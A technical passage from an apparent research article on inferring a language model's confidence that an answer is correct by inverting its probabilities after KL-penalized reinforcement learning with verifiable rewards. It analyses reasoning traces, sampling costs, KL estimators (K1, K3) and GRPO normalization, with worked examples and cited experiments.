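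A small β does not reduce errors that grow with the log-ratio. If a run stops when the gaps between log-ratios are only half as wide as the formula requires, the recovered differences are half as large as they should be, whatever β is. The example again gives (0.47, 0.32, 0.22), the same result as using half the true β. Oh and colleagues assumed that the public models they studied were close to the best policy, and admit that this is barely possible to test without the full training details.

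### If β is unknown

Without β, the log-ratios still rank the answers by their chance of being correct and give the relative spacing between those chances. In the example, B is three fifths of the way down from A to C. But the gap between A and C could be 0.5 or 0.05, because the best policy depends only on the size of the reward relative to β, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also points out.

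Because each chance must lie between 0 and 1, β has an upper limit. The log-ratios of A and C differ by 5, so their chances would differ by more than 1 if β exceeded 0.2. If the chances must also sum to 1, the limit falls to 0.143, where C's chance reaches 0. β can be arbitrarily close to 0, which makes every recovered chance nearly 1/3.

The same β applies to the whole run, so the question with the largest gap sets the ceiling on β. If the model is certain of the answer to some question, that question's gap is exactly 1/β and the ceiling equals the true β. But with thousands of noisy measurements, the largest gap is likely to be an overestimate, which would put the ceiling below the true β.

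We can't determine β from two answers alone, because the change in log-odds is one measurement and there are two unknowns, β and the chance that A is correct. If training raises the probability of A from 60% to 80.3%, its log-odds rise by 1. That implies a 0.55 chance that A is correct if β = 0.1, 0.75 if β = 0.5, and 1 if β = 1. Listing more answers doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown chance along with a new log-ratio.

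An anchor does help, because it adds a log-ratio without adding an unknown. The log-ratios of A, B and C exceed the abstention's by 6, 3 and 1. Multiplying these differences by β gives the chances of being correct, which must sum to 1, so β = 1/10. The check described earlier is then no longer available, because the anchored chances sum to 1 by construction.

Labelled questions are another solution. Take two-answer questions and, for each, pick the answer whose log-odds rose during training. Averaging the two-answer formula over these questions gives

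$$\text{accuracy of the picked answers} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{average rise in log-odds}.$$

If the average rise is 6 and the picked answers are right 80% of the time, β is 0.1. With 100 labelled questions, the measured accuracy would typically be off by 0.04 and the estimate of β by about 0.013. The questions should resemble those used in training. Fitting β to labels is already a mild form of recalibration.

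If every answer is certain to be right or wrong, β can be calculated from just two accuracies, because Dymetman's formulas make 1/β equal to the rise in the log-odds of the model's overall accuracy. The three-answer example doesn't meet that condition. Its accuracy rises from 41% to 59%, so this method would give a β of 1.37, nearly fourteen times the true value. No policy can be right more than 60% of the time on such questions, so accuracy stops rising long before the penalty would stop it.

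### If the reference model is unavailable

You can't tell from the tuned policy alone whether an answer is probable because training made it so or because it was probable from the start. Any policy could be an untuned reference model whose answers are all equally likely to be right. High probabilities can also come from training that never checks answers. Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the response, the best policy is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. This policy is sharply peaked, much like one trained on correctness.

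How much the reference model matters depends on β. Inverting the three-answer example as if the reference model gave each answer a probability of 1/3 yields (0.65, 0.30, 0.06) at β = 0.1, which is not far from the truth, but (1.08, 0.26, −0.34) at β = 1. The error in the estimated difference between two answers' chances of being correct is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their true reference probabilities, so the reference model matters less when β is small. But even at β = 0.1, if the reference model gave one answer a million times the probability of another, the error is 1.4, while the true difference can be at most 1.

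A related model can replace a missing reference model, though it works less well. Oh and colleagues measured the difference by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference model. For each of 64 new puzzles, they drew 128 attempts and used log-ratios to select one. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, using the true reference model selected a successful attempt on every puzzle. Using the base model behind the instruct version did much worse, beating a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Averaging the weights of the base model and the final model closed about 60% of the gap between these two results. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes go wrong at random, all three references gave similar, modest improvements.

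Those results concern picking one good attempt out of many, which requires only a rough ranking. Recovering a credence requires accurate differences, so a stand-in that works for selection may be too inaccurate for inversion.

### Inferring rewards and beliefs from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's reward from its behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus of known strength for acting randomly, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one per situation. If each situation is a question, the unknown is the constant β ln Z.

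As with correctness training, behavior reveals little about the reward if there is no penalty. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward that is the same for every action would then explain any behavior. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic policy contains no information about how much worse the other actions are.

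Cao and colleagues prove that, in problems with many steps, observing the same reward under two different discount rates (how heavily the agent weighs later rewards), or in two sufficiently different environments, determines it up to a single constant. The discount-rate method relies on future rewards, so it does not help with a question that the model answers once. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy that turns action values into probabilities in the standard exponential way contains the same information as the advantage function, which measures how each action's value compares with the best available. So the general theory gives no way to recover the missing constant. Credences are easier to recover than most rewards because the developers know what counts as 0 and what counts as 1.

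Economists use a closely related formula in models of *rational inattention*, where learning what the options are worth is costly. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, build on Matějka and McKay's 2015 result that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to how often the person chooses it overall, multiplied by e^(payoff/λ), where λ is the unit cost of information. The overall frequency corresponds to π₀ and λ to β, although the frequency depends on the person's own choices, whereas a reference model is frozen.

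Kristensen and Zhu set the payoff of the "outside option", such as buying nothing, to 0 by convention. The checker actually gives abstentions a reward of 0, so here we can recover actual chances, not just relative ones. Kristensen and Zhu also show that when an option's payoff changes by a known amount, λ equals that amount divided by the resulting change in the option's log-odds against the outside option. Labelled questions identify β in much the same way. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) shows that λ can be identified even when people's tastes are unobserved and of unknown distribution, if the data include one observed factor that changes payoffs (such as the wage for a task) and another that changes the cost of information.

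Choices generally depend on both payoffs and beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, points out that if firms' beliefs may be mistaken, researchers have to identify beliefs and payoffs together, which is difficult. In correctness training the payoff is known, so researchers only have to identify the beliefs, or their counterpart in a language model.

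Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, using a loss that weighted errors on pneumonia cases more heavily. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the score that minimizes expected loss for an image with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 0.99, so the raw scores were badly miscalibrated. Caplin and colleagues used the known loss to solve for the underlying probability without further fitting, and the corrected scores closely matched the actual pneumonia rates. This is an easier case than reinforcement learning because the loss in supervised learning directly rewards a graded score.

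Inverting a distorted score recovers the probability that the model learned, but the distortion may have caused the model to learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained some pneumonia classifiers with a 99-to-1 weighting and others without it, then adjusted the second group's scores to suit the same weighting. The adjusted classifiers had a 7% lower loss, even by the weighted measure. The researchers attribute this to the weighting pushing most scores close to 1, after which learning to tell the images apart brings little further benefit.

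## Measuring an answer's probability when the model reasons before answering

The inversion needs each answer's probability under the tuned policy and under the reference model. If the models answer at once, these are easy to calculate. A reasoning model, however, first writes a *trace*, z, which is text that works towards an answer, and only then writes the answer a. The probability that it gives the answer at that point is π(a|z), the probability of a after that particular trace. The answer's own probability is an average over all the traces that the model might have written:

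$$\pi(a) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\pi(a|z).$$

These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose that in the three-answer example, 50% of the reference model's traces conclude that the answer is A, 30% conclude B and 20% conclude C, and the model then almost always gives the answer its trace reached. The final token has a probability near 1 in every response, even though π₀(A) is 0.5 and π₀(C) is 0.2.

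### The best policy over traces and answers

The KL penalty covers the whole response, so the formula applies to a trace and its answer taken together. Let p(a|z) be the chance that a is correct after trace z, meaning the share of the occasions on which the model writes z where a is right. The best policy is then

$$\pi(z,a) = \frac{\pi_0(z,a)\,e^{p(a|z)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Sometimes the trace adds no information, so p(a|z) equals p(a) for every trace z. This is plausible for questions of pure recall, where the candidate a trace settles on may be a matter of luck. Every trace that ends in a then has the same factor, e^(p(a)/β), so summing over these traces gives the formula for models that answer at once, except that π(a) and π₀(a) are now total probabilities over traces ending in a. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) state this formula for reasoning models in *Escaping the Verifier*, and *Relative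 Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) proves a general version for multi-step processes.

At β = 0.1, training in the example raises the share of traces that end in A from 50% to 96.8% and cuts the share that end in C from 20% to 0.26%. It hardly changes the final token's probabilities after a given trace. Suppose that after a trace ending in C, the reference model gives A and B one chance in a million each. The best policy still gives C 99.98% at that point, although C has only a 0.1 chance of being correct. In principle, the inversion still works, because A's probability rises by a factor of 148 relative to C's, and 0.1 × ln 148 = 0.5, the true difference between their chances of being correct. But the reference model writes a trace ending in C and then answers A only once in five million responses, so a real training run has almost no opportunity to learn this increase.

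Working through a problem usually does add information. Two multiplications may look equally hard at first, but they lead to different intermediate results, and an answer that has passed a check is more likely to be right than a guess. The formula for the whole response then splits into two parts:

$$\pi(a|z) = \frac{\pi_0(a|z)\,e^{p(a|z)/\beta}}{Z(z)}, \qquad \pi(z) = \pi_0(z)\,\frac{Z(z)}{Z},$$

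where Z(z) is the sum of π₀(b|z) e^(p(b|z)/β) over all answers b. The left-hand equation has the familiar form, so inverting the final answer's probability gives the chance that it is correct after that trace. The right-hand equation shows that training favors traces that lead to answers with high chances.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same result token by token. At the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio equals any reward for that token plus the change in the best net score still available. The checker gives a reward only at the end, so the log-ratio of a token in the trace depends only on how much that token raises or lowers this score. After trace z, the best net score available is β ln Z(z). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that a quantity of this form lies between the average and the maximum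 reward over the reference model's possible continuations. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

Take a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them right. The reference model writes a trace that checks A 20% of the time and a trace that guesses 80% of the time, and after either trace it gives A 60%. Answer A is right 90% of the time after a check and 55% of the time after a guess. With β = 0.1, the best policy looks like this:

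| | Check | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of the trace | 20% | 80% |
| Best net score after the trace | 0.849 | 0.521 |
| Tuned probability of the trace | 87% | 13% |
| Tuned probability of A after the trace | 99.98% | 80.3% |
| Chance of A recovered from the final answer | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The tuned policy gives A a total probability of 97.4%. Inverting that total as if the traces were uninformative gives 0.66, but A is right in 85% of the tuned policy's responses. To get 0.85, one has to invert the final answer's probability after each trace and then average the results over the tuned policy's traces.

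The 87% in the table assumes that p(a|z) stays the same however often the model writes each trace. If training made the model write "the check succeeds" on every question, a successful check would become weaker evidence. The formula for how often the tuned policy writes each trace would then fail, but the inversion of the final answer would still hold if p(a|z) were measured on the traces that policy writes.

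Training may also leave the final step almost unchanged. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats RLVR as a choice among reasoning patterns with different success rates, and argues that changing which pattern the model chooses is much easier than changing how it gets from a pattern to an answer. If the final step is unchanged from the reference model, all its log-ratios are zero, and the inversion wrongly gives every answer the same probability.

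### Estimating an answer's total probability

Cai and colleagues point out that the sum over traces has too many terms to compute. The basic alternative is to sample many complete responses to the same prompt from each model, extract the final answers, group equivalent answers and count the responses in each group.

The sampling settings should match those used in training, which usually means a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's distribution over answers changes as it reasons, by drawing 16 continuations from each of many points along a trace. It samples at a temperature of 0.7 and, at each step, only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. These settings are reasonable for comparing how models reason, but they suppress the rare answers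 that an inversion depends on. The researchers describe their analysis as computationally demanding, even with only 16 continuations per point.

Nakkiran and colleagues group answers using text patterns for most mathematics responses and a separate language model for other responses. For an inversion, answers should share a group only if the checker treats them as the same. If it accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", the two belong in separate groups even though they mean the same thing, because they have different chances of being marked correct.

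Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues put responses with no readable answer into a separate group. Such a group could serve as an anchor if training included those responses, because a response that the checker can't read normally gets a reward of 0. Cai and colleagues, for example, leave responses that exceed a length limit out of their training objective, so the formula can't be used to predict how common those responses will become.

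Counting is expensive for rare answers. For a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability q at least once, the number of responses needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, B has a probability of 0.029 and needs about 100 responses, while C has a probability of 0.0026 and needs about 1,150. A sample of 1,150 responses would contain C about three times on average, so the estimate of C's probability would typically be off by more than half. That error would shift C's recovered chance relative to A's by about 0.06. Reducing the typical error in C's probability to 10% would take about 38,000 responses.

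A sample of 50 responses, the number that Nakkiran and colleagues draw, would not include C 88% of the time. From its absence we could conclude only that the model probably gives C less than 6% of the time, and so that C's chance of being correct is at least 0.19 lower than A's. The true difference is 0.5. Larger samples are feasible for a small set of questions. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses 4,096 traces for each of 30 competition problems, and in a sample of that size C would appear about 11 times.

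One can also calculate each candidate answer's probability after each trace in a sample and average the results, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does. This gives every candidate a nonzero estimate and works well if the traces leave the answer uncertain, but it helps little if each trace settles the answer. In the example, the best policy gives C less than one chance in a hundred million after a trace that ends in A, so C's average stays far below 0.0026 until a trace ending in C is sampled.

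We can avoid this problem by sampling from the reference model, which reaches C in a fifth of its responses. For each response that reaches C, we divide its probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the reference model. The average of these ratios estimates π(C)/π₀(C), the ratio used in the inversion. This is a form of *importance sampling*, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and reweighting the results. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to find random inputs that lead to a rare output, since plain sampling takes too many attempts.

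If the run has reached the formula and the traces add no information, every response that ends in C has the same ratio, 0.013, and a handful of responses is enough. Widely varying ratios are a sign that one of those conditions fails. They also make the estimate unreliable, because a few responses with large ratios dominate the average. If the logarithms of the ratios are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 100 responses give about as much precision as 37 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 3, it takes about 8,000 responses to match the precision of one. Long traces make wide variation likely, because small differences add up over thousands of tokens. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) gives another reason to expect variation. In theory, training does not favor changing the proportions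 among correct responses, but models trained with RLVR do become less diverse.

### Whether final tokens carry confidence

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured how training changes the final token's probability. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two kinds of task. One was answering multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science, from CommonsenseQA (five options) and OpenBookQA (four). The other was labelling messages from OpenAI Moderation and XSTest as safe or unsafe. They trained the models on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, and kept OpenBookQA and XSTest for testing on unfamiliar data.

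They compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the correct label immediately, with the same loss as in pretraining. In the GRPO runs, the model wrote a trace before its label and received the usual correctness reward, with 32 responses per question. The runs had no KL penalty. In each case, confidence was the probability of the final token, the one that states the decision. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent:

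| Test set | Model | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| | 4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| | 8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| | 4B | 88.4 / 10.7 | 89.8 / 4.8 | 92.8 / 6.7 |
| | 8B | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
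| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| | 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| | 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |
| | 4B | 80.9 / 18.2 | 86.2 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| | 8B | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning gave lower ECE in all twelve. The accuracies may be slightly too high, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their performance on the test set. GRPO reduced ECE a little, mostly by making the models right more often. If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE equals its error rate, and the GRPO models are close to this. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.7B GRPO model was wrong 26.3% of the time and had an ECE of 24.4%.

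The models were already overconfident before training, so these results do not show that GRPO caused the overconfidence. They also do not cleanly compare two training algorithms. The supervised model writes no trace, so the probability of its final token is the answer's total probability, π(a). For the GRPO model, the final token's probability is π(a|z), the probability of the answer given the trace z. This can be near 100% even if the model would choose a different answer on its next attempt.

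Yaldiz and colleagues then checked whether the models produced better-calibrated responses that reinforcement learning could have rewarded. They drew 64 responses per question from the untrained Qwen3 models at temperature 1 and recorded how often the final token had a probability above 0.99. The shares for the three models, from smallest to largest, were 97.6%, 98.9% and 99.9% on CommonsenseQA, and 99.8%, 94.6% and 97.2% on OpenAI Moderation. They conclude that there were almost no calibrated responses for training to reinforce.

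To find out why, they replaced a model's trace with one from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different label. The model switched to the label the new trace supported in 92% to 100% of cases, and its final token still had a probability very close to 1. The final token therefore mostly copies the trace's conclusion, even if the trace is about a different question.

This is good evidence against reading confidence from the final token, and it also casts doubt on inverting that token's probability. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, the direct push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. A token at 0.999 therefore gets a push 500 times weaker than a token at 0.5, and its log-ratio may stay far from the formula's value. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that ordinary RLVR can't produce calibrated confidence in such tasks, so they train the final token's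 probability directly. But their tests concern only π(a|z). The shares of 64 responses that give each option estimate π(a), and those shares can vary between questions even if every final token is at 99.9%. Because the runs had no penalty, they can't show whether the formula would recover p(a) from those shares.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same problem in models that answer questions about images, and compared the two quantities. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one and about 0 if the ranking is random. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the answer's token probability scored 0.432 for a Qwen3 model that answered at once and 0.011 for a version trained to reason. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, which estimates that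 answer's total probability, scored 0.345 for the first model and 0.767 for the second.

Welch and colleagues also tested whether the trace was responsible. In 3,900 responses to general-knowledge questions about images, all with traces that mentioned the final answer, they masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

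Agreement between samples did not work well on every task. On pet breed identification, where the reasoning version was slightly less accurate, its score fell from 0.525 to 0.223.

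## Which formula holds for the training algorithm that was used

The inversions so far assume that training maximizes the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the KL penalty. Code called "KL-penalized" often maximizes something else. It may estimate the divergence in a way that changes the penalty, or rescale the rewards before using them. Either one changes the policy that training converges to, and therefore the formula for recovering p(a). With the wrong formula, a 0.9 chance of being correct can come out as 0.65 or as 1.

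All the formulas below come from one condition. Take a question with two answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right, and let π and π₀ be A's tuned and reference probabilities. Training settles where moving a little probability from B to A raises the reward β times as fast as it raises the penalty. For the net score, the reward rises at the rate p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and the penalty at the rate logit π − logit π₀, which gives the simple two-answer inversion. For other algorithms, the condition is the same but the rates differ.

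### Two estimates of the divergence

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the code estimates the divergence from the responses it samples. The two common estimates are called K1 and K3:

$$\mathrm{K1} = \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

K1 is the log-ratio. In the earlier example where training moves the policy from 60/40 to 80/20, K3 is 0.038 for A and 0.307 for B, and K1 and K3 both average 0.092, the true divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

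The code can subtract β times either estimate from the response's reward, as if the checker had given a lower mark, or add β times the estimate to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the divergence depends on the policy both through how often each response comes up and through each response's log-ratio. An estimate in the reward captures only the first effect, and an estimate in the loss captures only the second.

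For K1, the second effect averages out to zero. If A's probability rises from 0.8 by a tiny amount δ, the logarithm of A's probability rises by δ/0.8 and that of B's falls by δ/0.2. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the two changes cancel. K1 therefore gives the whole gradient if it is in the reward, and no penalty at all if it is in the loss. This table gives the penalty's rate in the 80/20 example (calculated here) alongside Shah and colleagues' findings:

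| Estimate and place | Penalty's rate at 80/20 | Gradient correct? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.981 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.269 | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 1.25 | No | Stable |

The correct rate is logit 0.8 − logit 0.6 = 0.981. With K3 only in the reward, the rate in this example is −0.269, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to this setup's high bias and variance, and a penalty with the wrong sign would be an extreme case of bias. Using the same estimate in both the reward and the loss gives the correct rate for K1 and K3. For K3, the two contributions are −0.269 + 1.25 = 0.981.

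Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K3 in the loss was stable but did worse than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, in relative terms, than with K3 in the loss. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether either policy reached the probabilities its formula predicts.

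A third estimate, K2, is half the square of the log-ratio. Its average is not the KL divergence, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single choice. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) repeats the derivation. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimates in the loss, for models that do not write strictly from left to right. With K1, the policy drifted without limit, and with K3, the gradient spiked suddenly, so the paper uses K2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives another correct option, which averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one.

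K3 in the loss matters most in practice, because the original GRPO algorithm uses it. Tang and Munos say that the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct may also be affected by such mistakes. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in the libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Choosing a formula therefore requires the run's configuration file, since a paper that only reports "a KL penalty with β = 0.04" doesn't give enough information to tell which formula applies.

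### What K3 in the loss converges to

Differentiating K3 penalizes the divergence with the two models swapped, KL(π₀‖π). Tang and Munos give the resulting best policy, which with correctness as the reward is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\lambda - p(a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(a) = \lambda - \beta\,\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In a small experiment where everything could be calculated exactly, the policy approached this target rather than the exponential formula.

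In the three-answer example, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), chances of being correct (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 0.1, the K3 policy is (0.880, 0.084, 0.036). Under the true penalty it would be (0.968, 0.029, 0.003). Applying the simple inversion to the K3 policy and making the chances sum to 1 gives (0.47, 0.29, 0.24), which more than doubles C's chance of being correct. The K3 inversion multiplies each reference-to-tuned ratio by β and subtracts the result from a constant λ. The three products are 0.057, 0.357 and 0.557. If the chances must sum to 1, λ is 0.657, and the subtraction returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

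The K3 policy makes weak answers easier to observe. At β = 0.01, the true penalty gives C a probability of 8 × 10⁻²³, but K3 gives it about 0.4%, enough to appear about 40 times in 10,000 responses. However, the K3 inversion is more sensitive to measurement error. A count of 40 is typically off by 16%, which shifts C's recovered chance by about 0.08. With the simple inversion, the same relative error would shift it by less than 0.002.

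For two answers, the penalty's rate is (π − π₀)/(π(1 − π)), so the inversion becomes

$$2p - 1 = \beta\,\frac{\pi-\pi_0}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Reasoning models add a complication, because the code usually applies K3 to each token separately. Tang and Munos point out that this loss ignores how a token affects the penalties on later tokens. No tokens follow the final answer token, so we can still apply the K3 formula to its probabilities after a given trace. But the loss does not penalize trace tokens for leading to text where the two models differ greatly, so the formula does not hold for the answer's total probability over all traces.

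### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO also changes the reward's rate, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes a response's score, or *advantage*. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the effect of this division when the reward is 1 or 0. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability t, the average update in a large group increases 2 arcsin √t instead of t. The slope of that function is 1/√(t(1 − t)), so improving from 50% to 51% counts about twice as much as it would without the division, and improving from 99% to 99.1% counts about ten times as much. Davis and Recht see no clear reason to prefer this scale. They also note that a sufficiently flexible policy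 ends up always answering correctly whichever increasing function of t it maximizes. Here, the function matters because the policy has to treat questions with different answers alike.

In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the policies at which GRPO settles when K3 is in the loss. For two answers and large groups, the more rewarding answer ends at the probability that satisfies

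$$\beta(\pi - \pi_0) = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Neither answer's reward appears in this equation. If A always earns 0.6 and B always earns 0.4, their rewards differ by 0.2 and the group's standard deviation is 0.2 × √(π(1 − π)). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation cancels the 0.2, so a difference of 1 or 0.001 would give the same policy. With π₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, which was TRL's default at the time, the better answer ends with a probability of 99.96%.

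This result, which seems to rule out recovering p, assumes that each answer always earns the same reward. In correctness training, an answer's reward varies across questions that the model can't tell apart, and p comes from this mixture. All responses in a group answer the same question, so the checker grades them against the same label, but the label varies between groups. A is right in a share p of the groups and B in the rest.

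This lets us derive the reward's rate from Davis and Recht's result, a step taken here and not in their paper. In groups where A is right, the success probability is π, so moving probability to A raises the objective at a rate of 1/√(π(1 − π)). In groups where B is right, the success probability is 1 − π and the same move lowers the objective at the same rate. The average is

$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}} = \frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

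The dependence on p returns because the code divides by the standard deviation within each group, before averaging over groups. The formula would be different for a checker that makes independent random errors on each response, because those errors would add to the standard deviation.

### The GRPO inversions for large groups

Setting this rate equal to β times each penalty's rate gives two inversions, also derived here. If the code follows the true KL gradient, for example by putting K2 in the loss,

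$$2p - 1 = \beta\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0\bigr).$$

If it has K3 in the loss, as in standard GRPO,

$$2p - 1 = \frac{\beta\,(\pi - \pi_0)}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

Setting p = 1 in the K3 version gives Vojnovic and Yun's equation. Both equations replace the β in the unnormalized formulas with β√(π(1 − π)), which shrinks as the policy becomes more confident.

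Under the true KL gradient, this shrinking can leave the penalty too weak to stop the policy from always choosing A. With π₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, as π rises from 0.5 to 1, √(π(1 − π)) × logit π rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.663 at π = 0.917, then falls back towards 0. The right-hand side therefore never exceeds 0.04 × 0.663 = 0.0265, which corresponds to p = 0.513. If A's chance of being correct is any higher, no policy between 0.5 and 1 satisfies the equation. For p = 0.9, the reward's rate at π = 0.9 is 2.67, while β times the penalty's rate is 0.09. At π = 0.999 they are 25.3 and 0.28. The policy keeps moving until it always chooses A, whether p is 0.55 or 0.99. Recovering p = 0.9 would require β to be at least 1.21.

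Even for p = 0.51 there are two solutions, at π = 0.765 and π = 0.986. Gradual training from π = 0.5 would stop at the first. If π gets past the second, it continues to 1. Vojnovic and Yun found the same pattern for fixed rewards, with no solution below π = 1 if β is small and two if β is large.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) studied GRPO with the true KL penalty and a fixed correct answer for each question. After each round of training, the log-odds of success equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/(β√(q(1 − q))), where q is the success rate before the round, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that this process can settle only at success rates above the reference model's, and finds that 1 is almost always one of them. At β = 0.1, the added term is at least 20, so if the reference model answers a question correctly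 even once in a thousand attempts, the trained model should end up answering it correctly almost every time. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with this β on school mathematics problems, and average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions reached 1 and others oscillated. The average distance from the predicted values fell, then leveled off, so a real run can stop well short of the policy that an inversion assumes.

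K3 in the loss behaves better, because its rate grows fast enough near certainty to keep up with the reward's. With the same π₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the large-group formula gives these results:

| Chance that A is correct | Tuned probability of A | Chance from the simple inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9903 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.9994 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.9996 | 0.66 |

We can check the middle row by comparing the rates. At π = 0.99938, the reward's rate is 0.8/0.025 = 32, and β times the penalty's rate is 0.04 × 801 = 32. The simple inversion gives 0.5 + 0.02 × 7.38 = 0.65, because the tuned log-odds are only 7.38, whereas they would have reached 20 under the true penalty without normalization. The right formula recovers 0.9, but it requires an accurate value for B's probability, which is 0.06% here and would be 0.04% if A were certain to be right.

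With more than two answers, exactly one of which is right, the same argument gives

$$p(a) = \sqrt{\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a))}\,\left(\lambda - \beta\,\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}\right),$$

where λ again makes the chances sum to 1.

### Groups of ordinary size

The large-group formulas apply only when groups usually contain several responses with each answer. Runs commonly draw between 4 and 64 responses per question. At π = 0.9994, only about 1% of groups of 16 contain a B. In the other groups, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero.

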